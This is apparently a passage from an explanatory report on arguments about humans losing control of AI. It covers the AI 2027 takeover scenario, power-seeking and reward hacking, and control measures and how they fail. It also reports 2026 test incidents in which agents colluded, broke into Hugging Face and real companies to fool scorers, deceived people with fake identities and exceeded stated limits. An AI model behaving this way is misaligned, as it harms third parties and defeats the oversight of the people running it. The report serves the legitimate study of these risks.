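Slow diffusion elsewhere would delay job losses and new drugs, but not necessarily better AI, because the laboratories adopt AI early and face few of the usual barriers. Slow diffusion also offers limited protection against accidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had adopted them, although Narayanan and Kapoor write that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens.

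### The AI 2027 scenario

The best-known story of fast change is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, two weeks before *AI as Normal Technology*. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, which concentrates on AI that can do AI research:

1. In early 2027, China steals one of OpenBrain's best models, and both countries treat AI as an arms race.
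2. In March 2027, OpenBrain has AI that programs better than any person, and runs huge numbers of copies.
3. By September, a newer system does AI research better than people can. It makes a year's progress in about a week, and its human colleagues struggle to follow what it is doing.
4. Researchers find signs that this system is deceiving them. Somebody leaks their warning to the press, and a small committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

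The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee carries on because China is only months behind. The AI designs a successor that is loyal to it, makes a sham peace with its Chinese counterpart, and persuades people to let it build a vast robot economy. In 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts the suspect system and brings in outside researchers. They go back to models whose reasoning people can read, and build safer successors from there. Humanity survives and becomes very rich, but the small committee ends up with enormous power. The better ending depends on a few people with little accountability making good decisions, which is the danger described in the research on AI-enabled coups.

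In early 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues graded their predictions for 2025. They found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track. At that pace, superhuman programming would arrive in March 2028, about 35 months after the scenario's publication instead of 23. That delay of about a year is small compared with the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

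The early chapters were also easier to get right, because they mostly describe better coding agents and larger data centres, which both sides could have expected. The disputed steps are the acceleration once AI takes over research, and the speed at which robots, armies and governments then change. Kokotajlo's record suggests judging these two steps separately. He wrote an essay in 2021 predicting the years up to 2026, and Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate". They add that its predictions about the effects on society were mostly in the wrong direction, and that he has conceded this.

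## Why do some researchers expect humans to lose control, and what do others reply?

The "race" ending of *AI 2027* describes an AI takeover, but a story can't show that its events are likely. People who expect humans to lose control usually argue in steps. They expect developers to build systems that plan better than people and pursue goals over long periods. They also argue that training won't reliably give these systems the intended goals, and that most goals give a system reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown. People couldn't then regain control, they say, and competition keeps developers from stopping in time. Critics have a serious objection to each step, though some objections have held up better over time than others.

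### What "loss of control" means

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts chaired by Bengio, uses "loss of control" for cases in which general-purpose AI systems escape everyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". A chatbot that insults customers doesn't qualify, since its owner can switch it off. The EU's Code of Practice for AI models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines the term more broadly, to cover risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition applies even if a company can unplug a model but can't correct it.

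Permanent loss of control need not mean extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that the outcomes could vary in severity but that people would be stuck with them indefinitely.

Loss of control can also be active or passive. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes active cases, in which systems evade or oppose human oversight, and passive ones, in which people delegate important decisions because they trust the systems or fear falling behind competitors. The step-by-step argument concerns active loss of control, which requires systems that can undermine control and tend to do so. The relevant abilities include evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The *International AI Safety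 Report 2026* itself describes early signs of such abilities in current systems, but not at a level that would allow loss of control.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Bengio is less certain of that outcome, but he argues that nobody knows how to rule it out and that this is reason enough not to build such systems yet.

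### Will machines plan better than people?

Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason why human intelligence should be near the limit of what is possible. Transistors switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, and a trained AI system, unlike an engineer, can be copied in minutes.

LeCun thinks large language models will never reach human-level intelligence, because they learn from text and lack a working model of the physical world. He still expects machines to surpass people eventually, and he is trying to build the kind he thinks will do it. His objection is more to forecasts of when this will happen than to the premise that it will.

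Narayanan and Kapoor object that people should worry about power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. Modern humans are biologically much like their distant ancestors but vastly more powerful, because they have better tools. AI is another tool, so the fair comparison is between AI and people who use it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will be meaningfully more capable than those people at most real work. Chess is an exception, because a person helping a chess computer can do little better than accept its moves, but few tasks depend as much on speed. Where speed does matter, as in a nuclear reactor, people automate the parts that need it and keep control of the rest.

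This comparison works only if the AI on the human side is trustworthy. A government that asks one AI system whether another is dangerous gains little if both have the same hidden fault. Parts of mathematics have also started to look more like chess, as Alpoge found when he worked with Claude on the Riemann Hypothesis. oliviahelens also notes that Narayanan and Kapoor don't apply their account of human control to superintelligent AI, because they consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent.

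They offered a way to test their view in 2025, predicting that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They don't count experiments in which AI persuades people to give a little money to charity, since people often do that anyway. If AI could talk a security guard into unlocking a door he knows should stay shut, their case that humans can keep control would be much weaker.

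The two sides also disagree about where to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities may grow indefinitely, but they want to stop capable systems from gaining power, because even a brilliant system can do little damage without access to money, laboratories or other computers. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to talk or hack its way past such limits. It may not have to, because companies give AI agents access to email, code and bank accounts to make them useful.

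### Will they pursue goals for long periods?

In this argument, a system can have a goal without having feelings. A chess program protects its queen as reliably as a player who wants to keep it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training on long, difficult tasks favours whatever helps a system get around obstacles, so systems become more persistent as they become more skilled. Companies also pay for persistence, because an agent that gives up at the first error message is of little use.

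Bengio agrees that this is where the industry is heading but thinks developers could choose differently. In 2025 he and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. If it worked, it would show that great intelligence doesn't require long-term goals. But somebody could still turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve an aim and carrying out the answer.

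Narayanan and Kapoor expect the most worrying kind of agent, one trained to maximise a single objective over a long time, to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. Their example is a program trained to score points in a boat-racing game, which learned to circle the same targets forever instead of finishing the race. Their view seemed more plausible in 2025, when METR's 50% time horizon was still a few hours at most, than it does now. But an agent that works on a program for 16 hours may have no preference about anything that happens after it finishes. The argument for loss of control depends on agents having goals that reach beyond the assigned task, and long time horizons are only weak evidence of such goals.

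### Does training give systems the goals that developers intend?

Yudkowsky and Soares describe modern AI as grown rather than crafted. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a language model's outputs score well, rather than writing a goal into it, and they can't tell from those numbers what the model will pursue in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who like ice cream and use contraception. A taste for sugar and sex generally helped people pass on their genes until they invented new ways to satisfy it.

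Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objects that evolution is a poor model for AI training. Evolution could shape only genes, which set up a brain that then learned mostly on its own. Developers can correct a model's behaviour directly, example by example, and do so again when they find a problem. This gives them far more control than evolution had, although they can correct only the behaviour they notice.

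Nora Belrose and Pope attack a related argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). According to that argument, a model might behave well in training because it has the intended goal, or only because it has some other goal and expects to gain power later. There are many more goals of the second kind, so the argument's supporters conclude that training will probably produce one of them.

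Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that AI can't work at all. Suppose a network has learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs and must label 1,000 new ones. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label them, and nearly all get roughly half the photographs wrong. If training picked at random among the rules that fit the training photographs, the network would do no better than guessing. In practice it gets nearly all the new ones right, because training strongly favours some rules over others. The number of possible bad goals is therefore very weak evidence of how likely training is to produce one.

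This seems right as a criticism of counting possible goals, but it doesn't show that training favours the intended one. "Do what the user wants" and "do whatever earns a high score" lead to the same behaviour in every training example where the scorer judges correctly. Where the scorer makes mistakes, training rewards the second rule. So the stronger form of the worry is about what training rewards, and it doesn't depend on how many goals are possible.

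### Is the problem superintelligence or distorted intelligence?

Daron Acemoglu, whose work with Restrepo explains how new tasks have protected workers, accepts that training often rewards the wrong thing. He explained his view in a September article, which The Korea Times also published as *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026). Laboratories use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, to raise measures such as user approval and the share of tasks completed. Models then learn to cheat, flatter users and give wrong answers confidently. He thinks this explains why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though they had noted that doing so was outside their task.

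Acemoglu suspects that the damage builds up. Laboratories keep adjusting the same model for coding, law and mathematics, so each new skill may distort its behaviour elsewhere. He concedes that nobody can be sure, because the models are opaque. He compares the result with a car that has an impressive engine but no working steering or brakes. He sees no compelling evidence that models would escape human control if they were better trained and monitored. He would use simpler measures and confine models to narrow jobs.

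In an October reply, the economist Joshua Gans objects that a system can be "super AND distorted" (Gans 2026, *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*). He points to Bostrom's imagined machine that is told to make paperclips and takes over the world's resources to make more of them. Safety researchers have worried about this combination for years, because a distorted system becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable.

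Acemoglu differs from them in one respect, because he expects AI to be a "brittle house of cards" that malfunctions more often as people demand more of it. A system that keeps malfunctioning could hardly carry out a long plan against humanity. But as companies have trained models harder, the models have become capable of longer tasks, which fits poorly with his prediction.

Gans also objects to the remedy of confining AI to approved fields. He argues that most current uses of AI would not exist if companies had done this, and that only a few organisations would get to experiment. He would rather deal with AI's distortions after they appear, as societies do with the distortions people cause. That is sensible as long as people can repair the damage.

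### Why would a system seek power?

Many goals are easier to reach with more money, more computing hardware and nobody able to interfere. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates this with a robot that has to fetch coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose the robot scores one point for delivering the coffee and has a 2% chance of being switched off on the way. It can disable the switch first, but the effort lowers its score by 0.001 points.

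- If it leaves the switch alone, it expects 0.98 points.
- If it disables the switch, it expects 0.999 points.

So it does better by disabling the switch, although its score doesn't mention survival.

In a 2019 debate on this with Russell and others, LeCun argued that people confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, which evolution gave to some social animals but engineers needn't copy. He also thought that only very foolish engineers would leave safeguards out of the objective. In the example, fining the robot more than 0.019 points for touching the switch is enough to stop it from doing so.

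But the fine covers only the switch, so the robot could still lock the kitchen door or hide a broken cup from the person who might stop it. A more inventive system would find more ways to avoid interruption, and engineers would have to think of them first. They also can't add a term to a language model's goals as easily as to the robot's score. LeCun recognises this, and wants to replace language models with systems whose objectives and guardrails are part of the design. His optimism therefore applies mostly to AI he hopes to build, rather than to the language models companies are selling.

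Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary business practice would catch the problem early. If someone told a robot to get paperclips from a shop as fast as possible and it stole them, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. This is a strong reply to stories about machines that take orders too literally, but it is weaker against a system that behaves well because it detects that it is being tested.

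The incentive can also be very small. In the example, the robot gains less than two hundredths of a point. Similarly, a system with a modest task due in an hour would gain almost nothing from taking over a data centre. The worry is greater for open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible.

### Could people undo the failure?

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem with launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe for years on the ground, but they can't reach it after launch, and space may differ from the ground in ways they didn't foresee. Developers can likewise test their methods on systems too weak to take over, but those methods must then work the first time on a system that could. Amadori and colleagues list several ways such a system might prevent people from stopping it. It could copy itself to hardware that nobody else controls, become so embedded in power grids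 and other services that shutting it down would do great harm, or win over the people who decide whether to shut it down.

LeCun expects no such single moment. He thinks AI will improve over many generations, and that engineers will fix each one's faults as they did with jet engines. If a system goes wrong, he expects other AI systems to stop it, and thinks one designed only for that job should beat a general-purpose one with similar resources.

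Bengio answers that attackers sometimes have the advantage. Someone with a new virus would, for example. Defensive AI could also share the faults of the system it is meant to stop if the same companies train both in the same way.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the debate has concentrated too much on the extremes of trusting an aligned model completely and having a person approve every action. A person who has to approve every action soon does so without checking, or loses to a competitor who skips the approvals. They prefer to combine methods in between, several of which have protected ordinary software and machinery for decades. The last column gives a likely weakness of each method.

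| Control | How it limits an AI agent | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent gets only the access its task requires | Users grant more because it saves time |
| Monitoring | People or programs watch for unusual behaviour | The agent does too much for anyone to follow |
| Circuit breaker | The agent stops automatically at a set limit | The limit doesn't cover a harm nobody foresaw |
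| Reversible actions | People can restore the earlier state | Nobody can take back a leaked secret |
| Overseer models | A simpler, more reliable system checks a more capable one | The simpler system misses what it doesn't understand |

Together, these five controls could be very effective. If each missed one dangerous action in ten and their failures were unrelated, only one in 100,000 would get past all five. But if the same trick defeated every control, one in ten would still get through. The real figure depends on whether AI misbehaves accidentally or deliberately, because accidents are often unrelated, while an intelligent opponent would look for a trick that defeats all the controls.

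Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some leading models have already deceived people but regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals and use AI to detect deception, whereas the model can't inspect its developers in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a capable system would hide its intentions until it could win. Every earlier system would have to do the same, but several agents misbehaved openly in 2026, which gave people a warning they could use.

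### Why don't developers stop?

Developers could wait if they thought the danger was real, but most say they can't do so alone. After the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September and called the race irresponsible, Amodei agreed that progress should slow but said competitive pressure kept him from slowing down alone, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia distorsionada* (2026). A company that pauses bears the whole burden, while its rivals share the benefit and may be less careful.

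Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many industries, including steamboats, mining and meatpacking, raced to cut corners on safety until laws made companies bear more of the cost of accidents. In self-driving cars, the careful company did best. Waymo has a reputation for caution and leads on safety, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. They note that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because a power station accident mostly harms the country where it happens.

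These examples give more reason to regulate than to stay calm. Steamboats exploded for years before the law improved, and nobody could sue a company after a catastrophe that killed everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although it may be where governments feel the most pressure to race. Still, Anthropic has delayed training its next model, so competition doesn't prevent every pause.

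Narayanan and Kapoor take more seriously than most of their opponents the risk that a longer pause could concentrate power. If governments limit powerful AI to a few supervised companies, a superintelligence may be easier to stop, but those companies gain more power. Making it widely available would reduce their power but might make a superintelligence harder to stop. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* responds to a critic who accepts that AI's economic effects look normal so far but wants restrictions on which models companies may release. The paper favours resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and limit the damage, but acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in it.

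### Carlsmith's calculation

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined a similar chain of premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) and estimated the probability that each would hold by 2070, assuming that all the earlier ones did.

| Premise | Probability | Probability that all premises so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans strategically and outperforms people at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
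| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| AI that never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that does so but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

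His answer was therefore about 5%. In 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

The result is very sensitive to small changes. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points gives a product of 12%, while lowering each by ten points gives 1.8%. Few people could confidently say whether the chance of the third premise is 40% or 50%, so the calculation can't distinguish a serious risk from a rather small one. It is more useful for finding where people disagree. For example, LeCun would give the third premise a much lower probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor would probably do the same for the fifth.

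Yudkowsky thinks that estimating an event's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its stages biases the answer downward, and calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any stage a probability close to 100%, and even six stages at 90% each multiply to only 53%. In Yudkowsky's example, Nate Silver in 2015 divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave each about a 50% chance, and concluded that Trump had a 2% chance of winning it.

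They also find it hard to update on the earlier stages. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard, in which case each of three things goes wrong with a probability of 90%. Otherwise each goes wrong with a probability of 10%. Somebody who looks at them separately gives each a 50% chance and multiplies to get 12.5%. But the true chance that all three go wrong is

0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%

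The first failure is strong evidence that alignment is hard, so the second and third failures should have probabilities of about 82% and 89%. Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional on the earlier premises, so his method is correct in principle. The objection is that people who use it tend not to raise the later probabilities enough. A single chain of premises also leaves out other routes to the same outcome, including a gradual one.

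The same method can also produce a high estimate of risk. If humanity's survival required six safeguards to succeed and each had an 80% chance, the probability of survival would be only 26%. The estimate can therefore be high or low depending on whether someone lists everything that has to go right for humanity to survive or everything that has to go wrong for a catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject such estimates. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and poker players can calculate their odds from the rules, but AI catastrophe has no past cases and no agreed model. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research could show this. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements resolved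 the question. But astronomers took the 2% seriously enough to keep measuring, and Carlsmith's estimate may likewise justify more research.

### Gradual disempowerment

The arguments so far assume an AI system that acts against people, but Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control without one. Economies, cultures and governments serve people tolerably well partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. If AI fills these roles, people may keep their votes and legal rights but lose much of the influence they had because they were needed.

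Drago and Laine's intelligence curse covers the economic part of this and much of the political part. Kulveit and colleagues also cover culture. AI systems could write most of what people read, choose what they see and keep them company. Habits and beliefs would then spread because they suit the systems or their owners, even if people don't benefit from them.

Each change also makes the others harder to resist. Companies that run on AI can pay for lobbying against limits on AI, and people who rely on AI friends and advisers may see no reason for them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) now includes this slow route among the ways humans could lose control.

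An invented example shows how sensible each step can look. An AI system makes 100 loan decisions a day and gets one wrong. A manager reviews them and catches half of the errors, but wrongly overrules 2% of the good decisions. The reviews leave the bank with about 2.5 mistakes a day instead of one, so it stops them. Ten years later, nobody at the bank knows how to judge a loan, so reviews would be even less useful. If the system then starts to favour borrowers who buy other products from its maker, no one at the bank is likely to notice.

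One objection is that somebody would still own the AI. If shareholders and presidents control it, most people have lost power to other people, which is an old problem with familiar remedies. elDiarioAR's *Daron Acemoglu, Nobel de Economía* quotes Acemoglu making a similar point. He thinks democracies are already losing control to AI because a handful of companies are developing it to automate work and centralise power, not because a machine will turn on its makers. In his exchange with Gans, he argues that democratic institutions should decide the direction of AI because it would be dangerous to leave that to experts.

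Kulveit and colleagues would reply that the owners are under the same pressure as everyone else. A chief executive who overrules a better-informed AI loses business to one who doesn't, and eventually approves whatever the AI recommends. That seems plausible for a company in a competitive market, but less so for a government or a monopoly, which can survive despite being inefficient.

Aligned AI could also warn people about what was happening and help them prevent it. But each system would work for its own user. A company's AI might correctly predict that society would be better off if all companies kept human managers, and still advise its own company to replace them before its competitors do. People have solved some problems of this kind, and have even held back useful technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the public backlash that severely limited nuclear power in many countries.

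They also expect market pressure to help keep humans in control, because poorly supervised AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. They think many people's jobs will consist of supervising AI and specifying what it should do. This could fail, as in the loan example, where the bank dismissed its reviewer because the AI made few mistakes. They take inequality, surveillance and the erosion of democracy very seriously, but consider these harms unlikely to be existential.

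It is also unclear how much control people have now. Most people did not choose the present housing market or the rules of social media, and few voters could change either. Kulveit and colleagues' case would be stronger if they showed that human influence was falling below its usual level. One practical measure of that influence is whether a bank, hospital or ministry could overrule its AI systems, or work without them for a month, without unacceptable losses or disruption.

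## What do tests and incidents show about control of today's systems?

Between April and July 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations' systems or tried to deceive real people while OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) were testing them. In September OpenAI shelved a new model because it didn't reliably stay within its instructions. These events are a partial test of the argument that training produces systems that pursue a goal against their makers' wishes.

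In all three sets of tests, people had told the agents to hack something and had switched off safeguards that normally block hacking. Testers do this to find the limits of a model's abilities, so the hacking itself isn't surprising. The more important questions are why the agents attacked people who had nothing to do with the tests, and whether the agents knew they shouldn't.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

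In early July OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of data. The instructions allowed agents to exploit only the flaw named in the task, and OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of them (22%), but that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents weren't supposed to be able to communicate, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them improvised a message board on shared internal software and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts,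 which included each agent's chain of thought, the notes a model writes as it works through a problem.

Within hours, the agents could calculate the hidden data for any task without doing the task. But they assumed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating, so they organised large research projects on how to fool it. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for clues about the scorer. About 700 agents joined the attack. OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read the record, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the calculated answers.

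OpenAI says the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Three days later it disclosed an attack "by an autonomous AI agent" without knowing whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, while investigating an alert about its systems, and stopped the tests.

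About 95% of the agents involved ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and never intended to release. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, but the version on sale had more safeguards than the one in the test. On 25 July, OpenAI ended all training and use of the experimental model.

### Anthropic's three incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, or about one in 23,500, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Claude's task was to find a hidden piece of data by breaking into a fictional company. The prompt described everything as a simulation without internet access, which was wrong because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic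 and the firm that helped run the tests. The three models involved behaved differently.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | In four runs, broke into a real company with the same name as the fictional one and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | Convinced itself that it was still in a simulation |
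| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then took the date on the computers, 2026, as proof that somebody had staged the environment. The package was online for about an hour before the registry's security systems removed it. One of the 15 affected systems belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.

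Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. That view is fair for the early part of each run, since a human expert in a staged exercise wouldn't stop to ask whether every computer was real. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7. In two of its four runs, the model reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, but it did not stop in any of them when it realised that the company was real. Anthropic is encouraged that the newest of the three models behaved best, though it warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

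### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks, using seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. But most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind. The runs therefore weren't independent, and 21% is a poor guide to what a different test would find.

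In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and ended every run within an hour.

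The testers made two mistakes. They didn't tell the agents what they must not do online, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the exercise appear to have no permitted solution. But some agents behaved this way even with the instructions needed to solve the exercise properly, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation.

Anthropic thought a prompt that spelled out which systems were off limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet. AISI's later tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that clear limits aren't always enough. AISI ran these tests entirely in simulation, with OpenAI's standard safeguards off, and looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that others will install. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6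 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which had fewer runs. In some tests, the instructions explicitly ruled out anything not on a list, but Astra still attacked unlisted targets. Sometimes it wrote that an action was out of scope, then took it anyway on the grounds that it was harmless.

### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, didn't always disclose accurately what it had done, and tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that it also did worse than its predecessor on two unnamed safety evaluations.

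Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes another improvement in the model, which was less likely to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI had seen the same tension in July, when the agents with more room to reason were more likely to end up on the message board. Companies can't simply train models to be less persistent, because customers pay for persistence.

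Control worked in this case. People tested the model, disliked what they found and kept it from the public, and there is no mention of harm in these accounts. But two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had built a model that was worse at staying within its limits than the one before it.

That same month, an agent in a training run got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions. The company stopped the run, then paused training, evaluation and other work involving tools for its most capable models. Eastern Eye reports that training will resume only when OpenAI is confident that it has better safeguards and alignment. In November, Anthropic announced a delay to its next model, which was at least the second time in three months that a leading company had held back training.

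### Did the tests fail, or the systems?

One could read these events as badly configured tests that better security engineering would have contained. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack an "outlier scenario" that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was mapping out what it could do, with some caution.

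OpenAI's best evidence for this reading comes from an experiment done after the incident. In preliminary results, models attacked systems outside the task over 100 times less often when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. Whether that is enough depends on how many tasks people give the models. To use invented numbers, if one difficult task in 100 led to an attack in test conditions, a hundredfold reduction would leave one in 10,000, or 100 attacks in a million such tasks. OpenAI also has a second model that reviews risky actions, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs it checked.

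The other reading is that the systems pursued their target beyond their instructions, and that the damage stayed limited because they aren't yet very capable. The transcripts support this. METR found that the agents often recognised the attack as outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In all the transcripts, only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none tried. A few held back. One refused to join because it judged the attack malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it would be social engineering. So training had instilled some limits, but they rarely changed what the agents did.

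METR's finding about motive supports both readings. It had an AI model classify 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. About 60 seemed to be mainly after information on the scorer, and about 30 mainly after answers or other agents' work. METR didn't check these classifications closely. It is reassuring that the agents wanted a passing mark and showed no hostility to people. They also aimed their attempts to falsify records at the automated scorer and hardly ever reasoned about hiding from humans. It is more worrying that so many sought information on the scorer, because knowing how to fool it helps with every task, unlike a stolen answer. Developers also rely on automated scorers to decide which behaviour to reward in training.

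Of the same 100 agents, 66 also showed interest in credentials or infrastructure for general use. That fits the theory that resources help with almost any goal, including passing a test.

The agents also sometimes pursued aims beyond their own tasks. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, so that other agents could learn from the results. Others arranged for information to reach the group after their own runs had ended. Many believed they had already lost their chance of passing, so they often sacrificed little, and the shared aim was still to beat one benchmark. But this behavior counts against the idea that an agent will have no interest in anything after its task ends.

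The attack also weakens LeCun's hope that some AI systems will police others. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand took part. The agents were mostly copies of one model that OpenAI had trained to cooperate, so a separate system trained only to monitor might do much better.

OpenAI's training records support Acemoglu's account of distorted intelligence. When the company searched them, it found that cheating had become more common during the training runs that led to the experimental model. In one task, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it exactly and received a reward. OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of such loopholes it has found. The faulty tests explain why the agents looked for another way to succeed, but not why so many took one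 they knew was off limits, which is more likely a result of training.

### How well did people contain the agents?

Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents, and AISI ended its own runs. Nobody stopped Claude during Anthropic's incidents, which the company found only later in its records. The three testers also took very different amounts of time to learn what had happened.

| Tester | Activity began | Tester understood what had happened | Who noticed first |
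|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 July | 20 July | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | April, for the earliest incidents | 24 July | Anthropic, in its search of old records |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | AISI's security staff |

Once people knew about the incidents, ordinary measures worked: ending runs, revoking passwords and deleting accounts, including 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created inside OpenAI's systems. None of these incidents comes close to meeting the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s definition of loss of control.

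Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, which an internal team noticed late that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty advised that the test could continue. On 5 July investigators found that agents had gained administrator rights over an internal system. The company took that system offline, fixed the flaw and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents were on the internet again the next day.

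This looks like ordinary organisational failure, of a kind that aviation and medicine have learned to reduce. But OpenAI had about two months of warnings, and the theoretical argument for loss of control holds even if developers can respond but do so too slowly.

Luck may also have helped. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR doesn't know why. AISI says that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow, and the outcome depended more on alert people than on any technical barrier.

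### Do systems behave differently when they recognise a test?

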